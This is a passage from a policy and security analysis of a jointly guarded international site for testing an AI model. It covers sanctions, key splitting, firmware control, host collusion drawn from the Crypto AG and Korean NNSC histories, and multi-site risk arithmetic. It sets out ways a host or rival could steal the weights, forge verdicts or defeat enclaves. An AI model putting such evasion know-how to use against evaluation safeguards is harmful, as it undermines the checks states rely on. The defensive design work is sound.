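Microsoft (2025) replied that it had never ceased or suspended its services to the court, and that it had been in touch with the court throughout the process "that resulted in the disconnection of its sanctioned official". Both statements could be true, since an organisation can keep its service while one of its accounts is closed. Who closed the account remains in dispute. The transcript in the Business and Trade Committee's *UK trade deal with the US, India and EU* (2026) records a Microsoft executive, Hugh Milward, telling British MPs in February 2026 that the decision was the court's. Microsoft has since reportedly called that answer inaccurate.

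Regardless of who carried it out, the American order took effect in The Hague without anyone entering the building or the Netherlands breaking a promise. As host, the Netherlands could do little. *How sanctions can weaponize US tech against the ICC* describes Dutch ministers talking to the court's suppliers to discourage them from doing more than the sanctions require. Suppliers have good reason to be overcautious, because Americans who help a sanctioned person risk up to 20 years in prison and a fine of $1 million.

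OFAC's *International Criminal Court Designation and General Licenses* (2026), a notice from the Treasury office that runs sanctions, added the whole court to the US sanctions list on 9 October. A temporary licence lets Americans continue ordinary dealings with the court, such as rent, salaries and routine services, until 7 April 2027. The State Department may adjust that licence depending on whether the court's member states make "meaningful progress" on American concerns, according to National Law Review's *U.S. Sanctions the International Criminal Court Itself*. A separate licence for telecommunications, business software and cloud storage has no stated end date. Peter Harrell, a scholar at Georgetown University, sees this second licence as an attempt to avoid strengthening Europe's campaign for digital independence, according to Cybernews' *US sanctions on the ICC strengthen the case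 for European tech sovereignty* (2026).

The software licence does not authorise exports that American law otherwise controls. A test site operating under the same terms could keep using its email but might not be able to replace a failed accelerator chip. Belgium has called for EU measures to block the sanctions, but these could leave companies that do business in both the EU and the United States subject to contradictory laws. Switzerland and Singapore could not rely on EU measures.

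The United States would be a founding member of the test site, so it probably would not sanction the operator while it still wanted the tests. It might more plausibly sanction one person, such as China's chief inspector or a chair whose vote annoyed Washington. Cybernews notes that Kimberly Prost, a sanctioned ICC judge, lost credit cards issued in the Netherlands and Canada. According to heise online's *Microsoft denies mail blockade at the International Criminal Court*, Microsoft's lawyers later concluded that customers must decide for themselves which employees may use its services. In a similar case at the test site, the operator's system administrator would face the demand to cut off the sanctioned person's access.

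The founding treaty could therefore bar A and B from sanctioning the operator or its staff. Door locks, user accounts and payroll should also run on software that the operator can keep using without the supplier's cooperation. The ICC is switching from Microsoft's office software to openDesk, an open-source German product, but it still relies on Microsoft elsewhere after decades of buying from a few suppliers. A new site has no old systems to replace, so it can avoid this dependence.

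### Orders to one person

Officials of an international organisation usually have immunity for what they say and do in their work. This immunity would stop a Geneva court from questioning the site's director about a test. It would not cover a private matter such as a drunk-driving charge, and hourly staff and contractors may have no immunity at all.

It also gives little protection against a person's own government. Article 7 applies to Chinese citizens as well as companies, and a citizen with family in China has reason to obey even if a lawyer in Geneva advises against it. American courts can also summon an American citizen from abroad to give evidence. Once the person is home, the host cannot object effectively or know what she has said.

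Legal demands to disclose information matter for people whom both sides have to trust, such as the chair and the operator's technicians, and for engineers from A's developer who hold foreign citizenship. They hardly matter for B's guards and inspectors, who already work for B. A and B could promise in the founding treaty not to question their nationals about anything they learned at the site, but neither could check whether the other kept the promise, so the site has to limit what each person knows.

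### Splitting the keys

An order can extract only what its recipient has or can obtain. A and B cannot list every judge, prosecutor and intelligence service that might issue one, and every immunity has limits, so nobody an outside government can compel should hold a complete key. A key here means anything that opens the weights or the questions by itself, including an administrator's password.

The key that encrypts the weights can be split into two strings with simple arithmetic. Suppose the key is 1011, though a real one would have 256 digits. A's developer picks a random string of the same length, say 0110, and compares the two digit by digit, writing 0 where they match and 1 where they differ. The result is 1101. Comparing 0110 with 1101 in the same way gives back 1011, but either string alone is consistent with every possible key, so its holder could surrender it under oath without revealing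 anything about the weights.

One half of the key should stay in A's capital and the other should travel with A's officer. When the test is due, officials in the capital check the signed fingerprint from the enclave and send their half over an encrypted line. The officer inspects the machine and enters the other half by hand. If the host forged the fingerprint, as the TEE.fail attack would allow, it would get only the half sent from the capital. If its police forced the officer to talk, they would get only hers. B can protect its 400 questions in the same way.

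Suppose each holder has a 5% chance of giving up their half, independently of the other. The chance that both do is 0.05², or 0.25%. A could instead make three shares, any two of which are enough, so that one absent officer wouldn't stop the test. The chance that at least two of the three holders give up their shares is about 0.7%, nearly three times as high. If each holder is unavailable 10% of the time, the test fails to start in 19% of cases with two halves and in about 3% with three shares. Two halves are still the better choice at a test site, because A has the original weights at home, so a missing half delays the test by a day but loses no data. For most secrets, the spare share would be worth having.

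A should create a new key for every session and destroy both halves afterwards. Nobody could then comply with an order that arrived a week later, even if the police had kept a copy of the encrypted file.

The table shows what one order could obtain under this arrangement.

| Recipient | Who could compel them | What they hold | What one order obtains |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's officer | The host, if her immunity fails | Half of the weights key | A random string |
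| B's officer | The host, if his immunity fails | Half of the questions key | A random string |
| Site director | Her home state, or the host if her immunity fails | Logs and guard rotas | Names, times and routines |
| Email or telephone company | The host, its home state, EU prosecutors | Messages and call records | Who spoke to whom and when, and any unencrypted messages |
| Chip maker | Its home state | Keys that sign software and certify chips | Altered software, or a certificate for a fake chip |

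The complete key is inside the machine during the test, which takes about 11 hours in the running example. Nobody should be able to log in remotely or alone, and forcing the door should trigger the wipe. The chip maker remains the weak point because it holds a different complete key.

### Software updates and repairs

A processor accepts new internal software, called firmware, if the maker has signed it. A government that could force the maker to sign an altered version could use it to copy the weights once the machine had unlocked them, without needing either half of the weights key. It is unsettled whether American courts can compel a maker to do this. In 2016 a judge ordered Apple to write software that would help the FBI unlock a dead gunman's iPhone. Apple refused, and the government dropped the case after finding another way to unlock the phone.

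If A is the United States, China would worry that its test questions could be exposed and the result falsified. When the site tests a Chinese model on American chips, the model's weights are also at risk.

A and B can end the maker's sole control over updates. Before any session, they agree on one firmware version, record its fingerprint, and then keep the machine off all outside networks. If an update is necessary, each state downloads the public version separately and compares its copy with the other's. A version altered only for the test site would not match the one sent to thousands of other customers. To avoid detection, the maker would have to send the altered version to everyone, and outside researchers might then find the change. Waiting, say, 30 days before installing an update would give them time to look.

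This makes the maker's signature only one of three required approvals, but it is the only one the chip checks. Guards, locked ports and a written procedure have to enforce the approvals of A and B, so anyone who reaches the machine alone with a signed update can install it without them. The delay also leaves a known flaw unpatched for a month. That is tolerable for a machine with no network connection and no weights on it, and if the flaw is serious, A and B can postpone the next session.

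A's computers also rely on certificates from the chip maker to check that a chip is genuine. The maker's government could order it to certify a fake chip, but the officer's inspection of the machine and her half of the key would remain as safeguards. The government could also order the maker to stop issuing certificates, as American companies had to stop serving sanctioned ICC officials. A and B should collect the certificates they need before each session and keep copies in both capitals.

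Routine vendor support also breaks the rule. Support engineers often log in remotely with full control, which gives a complete key to people whose own governments can compel them. Many systems also send the manufacturer a copy of their memory when they crash, and at a test site that copy could contain part of A's model. The operator has to switch off remote access and crash reports before the machine first starts.

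If a server fails during a test, the staff should wipe it, crush the parts that store data and restart the test on a spare. To show the manufacturer the fault, they can reproduce it later on another server running an openly available model. The warranty probably wouldn't cover the crushed parts.

None of these measures helps if the chip maker's government forced the company to build in a flaw before A and B bought the chips. Running the test on both sides' computers, as Cankaya proposes, would expose a false score, but it would also create more places where the weights could leak.

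## When the host sides with one rival

Joint guarding works only while both rivals want to keep the host away from the machine. If the host secretly colludes with B, the host's police stop watching B's agents outside the building, and B's guards stop watching the host's agents inside.

### Why two safeguards fail together

Suppose the host wants to help B copy A's weights. B's officers can tell the host the guard rota, the sensor positions and which of A's guards is least attentive. The host's customs officers can let B bring in a device like the 50-euro one that defeats commercial enclaves. During a session the host sets off a smoke alarm, which the fire brigade later blames on a faulty detector. While A's guard escorts the fire crew, B's guard attaches the device.

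A host acting alone would find it much harder to tamper with the machine unnoticed. Suppose A's guards and B's guards would each independently notice half of all attempts. The host alone would then go unnoticed in 0.5 × 0.5, or 25%, of attempts. With B's help, it would go unnoticed in at least 50%, and probably more, because B's guards can distract A's.

If the host sides with A, B's questions and the verdict are at risk. The host could use a stolen attestation key to fake an enclave. A's officers would not object, so B's inspectors would have to detect the fake on their own. If they missed it, A could read the questions and release a passing verdict. Splitting the questions key between two holders would not help, because both halves must be combined inside the machine.

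A host government can also side with one rival without knowing it, because a few of its intelligence officers can help a friendly foreign service while the foreign minister sincerely promises neutrality. Something close to this happened in Switzerland for a quarter of a century.

### The Crypto AG affair

Crypto AG was a Swiss company that made cipher machines, which foreign governments bought to keep their messages secret. The fullest official account of it is *Fall Crypto AG* (2020), by the Geschäftsprüfungsdelegation, the six members of parliament who oversee the Swiss intelligence services. They questioned 32 current and former officials, read secret files from a converted military facility, and obtained an internal American history of the operation. They had no doubt that the history was authentic, although it got some details about Switzerland wrong.

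Crypto AG had made its encryption machines in Switzerland since the 1950s, and its Swedish owner let the American intelligence services use the company for their own purposes. In 1970 those services and West Germany's foreign intelligence service became its joint owners. The Germans withdrew at the end of 1993. The company sold "strong" machines to some customers and "weak" ones to others. An intelligence service could break the weak machines' encryption with a realistic effort.

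In 1977 the company's former head of research warned the Swiss federal police that German and American intelligence services owned it and made it build weaknesses into machines for export. The police turned to the army's communications specialists, who did not obtain a suitable machine until 1982, from a neighbouring country. A year later the specialists could neither prove nor rule out manipulation, though the machine's circuits did not match its manual. They then concentrated on the machines Switzerland itself used, and the question of who owned the company went unanswered.

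Suspicions about Crypto AG came up again after Iran detained one of its sales engineers, Hans Bühler, for nine months and accused him of spying. The company dismissed him soon after his return in January 1993, and the press took up the story. In 1994 the police questioned Bühler and 20 other people connected with the company. Only two of them could describe any manipulation, and the police could trace the company's ownership only as far as a Liechtenstein foundation with West German capital. In May 1995 they concluded that they could not identify the real owners.

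The Swiss foreign intelligence service, then part of the army, had reliable information from autumn 1993 that American and German services owned Crypto AG and that the company exported machines with weak encryption. Yet it told the police that it had no indication of any foreign service behind the company. It wanted to read messages sent on those machines itself, so it collected customer lists and technical details of the encryption. After it became a civilian agency in 2001, it could keep getting those details only because the American services agreed. Philippe Bauer, a member of the committee, called the interceptions a service to the country, especially during a hostage affair in Libya, according to Swissinfo.

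Only the head of the service and one or two others knew of the operation at any time. A merged agency replaced the service in 2010, and its director heard about the weak machines that year. In 2017 officials explained to him how Switzerland had been able to exploit them, and he refused to accept a written note. No defence minister learned of the operation from either agency until August 2019, when journalists were already investigating. According to the American officials' history, a company director who sat in parliament told the defence minister about the owners in the 1990s. The company director denied having known, the former minister did not remember hearing it, and the committee could not establish whether it was true.

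The committee found that the Swiss and American intelligence services had acted by mutual agreement, which made the Swiss authorities partly responsible for what Crypto AG did. It considered the cooperation legal, but said the Swiss service's leaders had no right to put their own interests above a police inquiry or to hide such a politically important operation from their ministers. It also blamed the Federal Council, Switzerland's government. Swissinfo quotes the committee's view that the long concealment "highlights shortcomings in the management and supervision". The committee added that when the affair reached the Federal Council in 2019, the Council saw it as a historical matter and brought in an outside expert to study it, and so lost control of it from the start.

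The Federal Council replied in *Fall Crypto AG* (2021), rejecting the charge that it had missed the political importance of the case. It argued that the problem lay with intelligence staff, who had meant to keep the operation out of political control, since the rules already required the service to report all its operations to the minister every year.

A and B would have reason to worry about current Swiss law. The Geschäftsprüfungsdelegation concluded that the Swiss intelligence service may still use a company in Switzerland jointly with a foreign service to collect information about other countries, in which case the foreign service would not be committing illegal espionage. The law also does not require the Swiss service to treat all foreign states alike. The committee pointed out that companies in Switzerland benefit abroad from the country's neutral image, which makes them attractive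 cover for foreign spies. China could reasonably ask whether the firm that maintains a test site's generator might be part of such an operation.

The affair is weaker evidence about the site itself. Crypto AG was an ordinary company, without inviolable premises or guards from the states that stood to lose. The Swiss service joined a scheme that foreign services had already been running for 23 years, which is a smaller step than inviting a foreign service in. Record-keeping has also improved. Since 2014 officials have kept minutes of the minister's monthly meetings with the intelligence director, and the law now requires the service to archive its files properly. But the secret lasted another five years after the minutes began, because nobody raised it at the meetings.

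Exposure did Switzerland little harm. The Bundesrat saw no damage to the country's credibility and reported hardly any reaction from other governments. A covert adversary, which cheats only if it expects to stay hidden, would consider that a light penalty, so a host agreement has to set a heavier one.

### A neutral commission that split

A state can also be neutral in name but belong to one camp in practice. The Korean War armistice of 27 July 1953 set up a Neutral Nations Supervisory Commission to check the movement of troops and weapons into Korea. Its task, according to the armistice text quoted by Jonsson, was "supervision, observation, inspection and investigation", and it reported to a commission of officers from the two armies.

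*Die Schweiz und die NNSC* (Zala, Steiner and Bär, 2023) describes how each side chose its own neutrals. The UN Command, which led the forces defending South Korea, proposed Sweden, Switzerland and Norway. The northern side proposed Poland, Czechoslovakia and the Soviet Union. The UN Command rejected the Soviet Union, so in May 1952 the two sides agreed to drop both it and Norway, leaving two countries each. Switzerland's foreign minister, Max Petitpierre, complained to his colleagues that the Swiss had become the neutrals of one warring party.

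The commission's founders tried to balance it. Both sides promised to move troops and equipment only through ten ports of entry in the North and South, and every inspection team at those ports had members from all four countries. At the commission's first meeting, Sweden and Switzerland proposed rotating the chair every fortnight, starting with Czechoslovakia, according to minutes published by Dodis, a research centre for Swiss diplomatic documents.

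The Polish and Czechoslovak delegates still agreed on a position beforehand and voted together. If the Swiss abstained, those two won, so the Swiss felt obliged to vote with Sweden and came to look like an advocate for one side. The commission produced no joint report on the movement of weapons in its first six months. The Swedish and Swiss members of a sister commission on prisoners of war also filed a separate interim report, which the United Nations published with the main one.

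Observers disagreed about which side obstructed the inspectors. When the inspections ended in 1956, Time magazine called them a farce in which the teams "freely ranged South Korea" while Communist members blocked them in the North. Fritz Real, who led the Swiss delegation from February to September that year, saw serious obstruction in the South too. His 1956 report, *Schlussbericht des Chefs der schweizerischen NNSC-Delegation, Minister Real* (Real 2023), which Swiss historians have since published, described restrictions there that were hardly compatible with the armistice. He noticed that the Poles and Czechs insisted on seeing every announced shipment in the North, while in the South the teams often checked only the paperwork. He suspected them of trying to show that inspection worked better in the North. Zala and colleagues write that North Korea had stopped allowing inspections of its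 ports in February 1954, which is hard to reconcile with the shipments Real describes.

The four members of the commission were not hosts, and Poland and Czechoslovakia had far less freedom to contradict Moscow in 1953 than Austria or Singapore has to contradict Washington or Beijing today. So A and B can learn more from the commission about how to design a site than about how a host would behave. Because it had equal numbers of each side's friends, the commission deadlocked, which kept both false and true reports from going out under its name. Their known loyalties did make some members useful messengers. After North Korea seized the American ship *Pueblo* in January 1968, the heads of the Polish and Czechoslovak delegations used their contacts with the northern side to try to mediate.

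### One site, two sites or a divided model

A and B could protect themselves against a dishonest host by using more than one host. Suppose each possible host has a 10% chance of siding with one of the rivals, independently of the others, and that a host that takes sides always succeeds. Nobody has measured the 10%, and assuming that cheating always works is pessimistic.

With one site, the chance of a leak and the chance of a false result are each 10%. A host that sides with B can leak the weights and forge a fail, and one that sides with A can leak the questions and forge a pass.

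If A and B run the full test in two countries, either host can steal its copy, so the chance of a leak rises from 10% to 19% (1 − 0.9²). A false result would go undetected only if both hosts forged the same verdict, which has at most a 1% chance (0.1²). That limit falls to 0.5% if each host is as likely to favour A as B, because hosts with opposite loyalties would contradict each other. There is also an 18% chance that exactly one host has taken a side, which could leave A and B with conflicting verdicts and no way to tell which is right. A third site would allow a majority decision but raise the chance of a leak to 27%.

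A and B could also divide the model between two sites so that neither ever holds all of it. For example, if a weight is 7 and all arithmetic keeps only the last two digits, A can send 52 to one site and 55 to the other. These add up to 107, which becomes 7, but neither number alone gives any clue to the weight. To multiply the weight by 3, each site multiplies its own number by 3. The results, 156 and 165, become 56 and 65, which add up to 121. That becomes 21, or 7 × 3.

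In the real test, the weight is multiplied by a number that is also secret, because it comes from B's questions. B has to split its questions in the same way, and the two sites must exchange disguised messages to multiply the two hidden numbers. Cryptographers call this secure multi-party computation.

Sending messages between the sites takes time, because a language model works through a series of layers for every token it produces. Suppose it has 80 layers and each needs ten exchanges between the sites, which is probably optimistic. A signal takes about a tenth of a second to travel through glass fibre from Geneva to Singapore and back, so one token would take at least 80 seconds and a 2,000-token answer nearly two days. The sites could work on all 400 answers at once, but they would need much more equipment than the single server that can finish the ordinary test in 11 hours. Using Geneva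 and Vienna would cut the delay to about four hours per answer, but would not reduce the extra computing.

Dividing the model between two hosts protects the secrets better than it protects the result. A thief would need both hosts, so the chance of a leak falls to 1%. But either host can send back wrong numbers, which raises the chance of a false result to as much as 19%. The sites can add checks that catch wrong numbers, though these take still more computing, and if a check fails, the test stops without a verdict.

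| Arrangement | Leak | Undetected false result | No clear result |
|---|---|---|---|
| One site | 10% | 10% | 0% |
| Full test at two sites | 19% | At most 1% | About 18% |
| Full test at three sites, majority decides | 27% | At most 2.8% | 0% |
| Divided model, no checks | At most 1% | Up to 19% | 0% |
| Divided model with checks | At most 1% | At most 1% | About 18% |

If A is about to release the model anyway, it loses little by sending full copies to two countries. If theft of the model would be a disaster, a second site is worthwhile only if the model is split between the two sites, and A may decide that this takes too much computation.

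### Hosts with the same friends

These figures depend on the hosts choosing sides independently, which the Crypto AG affair makes doubtful. The Swiss service had access to the encryption details only with the American services' consent. In 2007 the Swiss service's director told the parliamentary committee that the service was expanding its work on codes with a European partner. If two hosts' services rely on the same American agency, one request from that agency could win over both.

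Suppose each host still has a 10% chance of siding with a rival, but if one does, there is a 50% chance that the other does too. The chance that both take sides is then 0.1 × 0.5, or 5%, instead of 1%. The risks of an undetected false result at two full sites and of a leak from a divided model are now up to five times as high. The risk of a leak from two full copies falls from 19% to 15%, because the hosts' cheating overlaps more often. If the hosts always acted together, all of these risks would be 10%, and the second site A and B paid for would not reduce any of them.

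The sites can share weaknesses even if both governments are honest. The same construction firm might build both rooms, or the same flaw might affect the chips in both.

A and B could therefore choose two hosts, one closer to the United States and one closer to China, which would be unlikely to forge the same verdict. But if both sites held the full model, A would be sending its weights to a friend of B's, and honest disagreements would be as hard to resolve as they were in Korea. The pairing makes more sense if the model is divided between the hosts, because a host that favours B gets only half the numbers and the other host has no reason to supply the rest.

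### Guards, lots and rotation

A and B could add guards from states that are neither rivals nor hosts. If the host sides with B, A's guards alone notice half of all attempts. Suppose two added guards would each also notice half, but each has a 10% chance of secretly siding with B. Each then has a 55% chance of missing an attempt, and the chance that they and A's guards all miss it is 0.5 × 0.55², or about 15%, compared with 50% for A's guards alone.

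The new guards' governments might want the weights too, so no guard should be alone with the machine, and any single guard should be able to stop a session. In Korea, a team of four nationalities gave no protection when two of the four followed the same instructions, and a majority vote among guards would have the same weakness.

**Choosing the host late.** Three countries could each prepare a room, and A and B could draw lots the day before a session. They can do this over an ordinary telephone line:

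1. Each state secretly picks 0, 1 or 2 and adds a long string of random characters.
2. Each sends the other a hash of its number and string, which fixes its choice without revealing it.
3. Once both hashes have arrived, each state reveals its number and string, and the other checks them against the hash.
4. They add the two numbers and divide by three, and the remainder picks the country. If both chose 2, the sum is 4 and the remainder is 1.

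The draw is fair as long as one of the two states picks its number at random. The random string matters because there are only three possible numbers, and without it a state could hash all three and see which one matched the other state's hash. A state that sees it has lost the draw might refuse to reveal its number, so the founding treaty should treat that as refusing the test.

Drawing lots among three countries doesn't reduce the risk that the host already favours one side. If each country has a 10% chance of doing so, so does the one chosen. Lots do help against a rival that has to recruit a host. If B can afford to try to buy only one of the three, and has a 10% chance of succeeding, the chance that the lot picks a host B has bought is about 3.3%. Drawing lots also gives a newly chosen host less time to rehearse. But A and B would have to negotiate three host agreements, obtain export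 permissions for three countries, and either guard three rooms or inspect them thoroughly before every session.

**Rotation.** Moving each session to the next country in turn increases the risk of theft. Over a full cycle of three countries, every host receives the weights, and the chance that at least one has taken a side is 27%. Rotation is more useful against forgery, because a host that forges results can affect only a third of the sessions, and A and B might notice if one country's verdicts regularly differed from the others'.

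Rotating staff is a cheaper safeguard. The Swiss in Korea often moved staff between the ports and headquarters so that everyone shared the isolation. That did not change how the delegations voted, because their instructions came from their capitals. Frequently changing the police officers and contractors at a test site would at least force a colluding host to let more people into the secret, and any of them might talk.

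### False accusations

These precautions give an honest rival ways to object, but a dishonest one can use them too. If A's model fails B's 400 questions, A can say that the host sided with B, and that claim may be impossible to disprove. If the model passes, B could likewise accuse the host of siding with A.

The Korean commission faced accusations that served the interests of the side making them. In November 1954 a senior South Korean military police officer warned its Czechoslovak and Polish members to leave the country within a week, according to a UN debate record. A speaker in that debate noted that the commission's evidence did not support the allegation that the North was building up combat aircraft. On 31 May 1956 the UN Command announced that it was suspending inspections in the South. It accused the northern side of systematically breaking the limits on weapons, and also made accusations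 against the Polish and Czechoslovak members. Real noted that most of the incidents the Command cited had happened between 1953 and the summer of 1955.

The United States had other reasons to want the inspectors gone. Zala and colleagues write that it had been considering reinforcing its forces in South Korea, which the commission would have had to report as a breach of the armistice, and that it had tried to get the commission dissolved. Some of the accusations may still have been true, since the two northern delegations did act together. Real thought that the commission had neither the authority nor the evidence to decide whether the UN Command's reasons were justified. Late on 8 June the UN Command gave the commission one day to withdraw its teams from the South, and that night all four members voted to comply.

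An accusation that the host forged a result is more credible if the accuser rarely makes false ones. Suppose state A fails 100 tests, and the host, siding with state B, forged five of those results. A protests all five. If A also protests a third of the 95 honest results, or about 32, only about one protest in seven is justified. If it protests 5% of them, about half are.

A and B could reduce false claims against the host by collecting complaints before anyone knows the score. After the model answers the last question, the test program would withhold the verdict until a senior officer from each state had either confirmed in writing that the host behaved properly or listed what went wrong. If either state complained, the operator would destroy the verdict and repeat the test in another country. A might still complain falsely if it suspects that its model will fail. To limit this, each state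 could be allowed two complaints a year, and a third would count as a refusal to take the test.

If evidence of collusion appears months later, the remedy should be a new test, because an automatic pass would reward A for making accusations. Before the original session, A and B would exchange fingerprints of the weights, the questions and the test program, so that A could not bring a safer model the second time. If the model is set to give the same answers every time and the second site uses identical machines, the new test should match the original word for word.

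For that comparison, the first site would have to release a 256-bit fingerprint of all the questions and answers along with the score. A malicious program could hide a message of about 30 letters in the fingerprint, which is a small risk for the weights and a slightly larger one for the questions. If the second site's fingerprint matches, A can maintain that the fail was forged only by claiming that both hosts sided with B. If the hosts are independent and as likely to favour A as B, the chance of that is 0.05², or 0.25%. If the fingerprints differ, one site has made a mistake or cheated, and a third test should show which site.

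A new test cannot settle an accusation of theft, because copying the weights does not change the score. Tracing marks in the weights would not settle it either, because A also has the marked version and could have leaked it to blame the host. A device found inside the server would be stronger evidence, but either rival could have planted it, so the joint forensic team should film itself opening the machines.

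The engineer who contacted the police about Crypto AG in 1977 was right, but investigators could not confirm his claim, even with a suspect machine and 21 witnesses. The evidence was in the intelligence services' own files, which took decades to come out. The host agreement could let officials report collusion directly to the arbitrators without breaking the host's secrecy laws. It could also require the host to keep every intelligence record that concerns the site. The Swiss service was still destroying papers from its foreign partners between 2011 and 2014, which the Geschäftsprüfungsdelegation considered unlawful.

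A minister's written assurance that no intelligence service is working against the site would prove little if the services don't tell ministers everything. Parliamentary overseers might be more independent, but the Swiss oversight committee also knew nothing of the Crypto AG operation until November 2019. An inspector who can enter the services' archives without notice would have a better chance of discovering such an operation. According to the Bundesrat, Switzerland's independent intelligence supervisor made an unannounced visit of this kind during the Crypto AG inquiry. If A and B asked for the same right, the host's partner services would probably object, because the archives also contain the partners' secrets.
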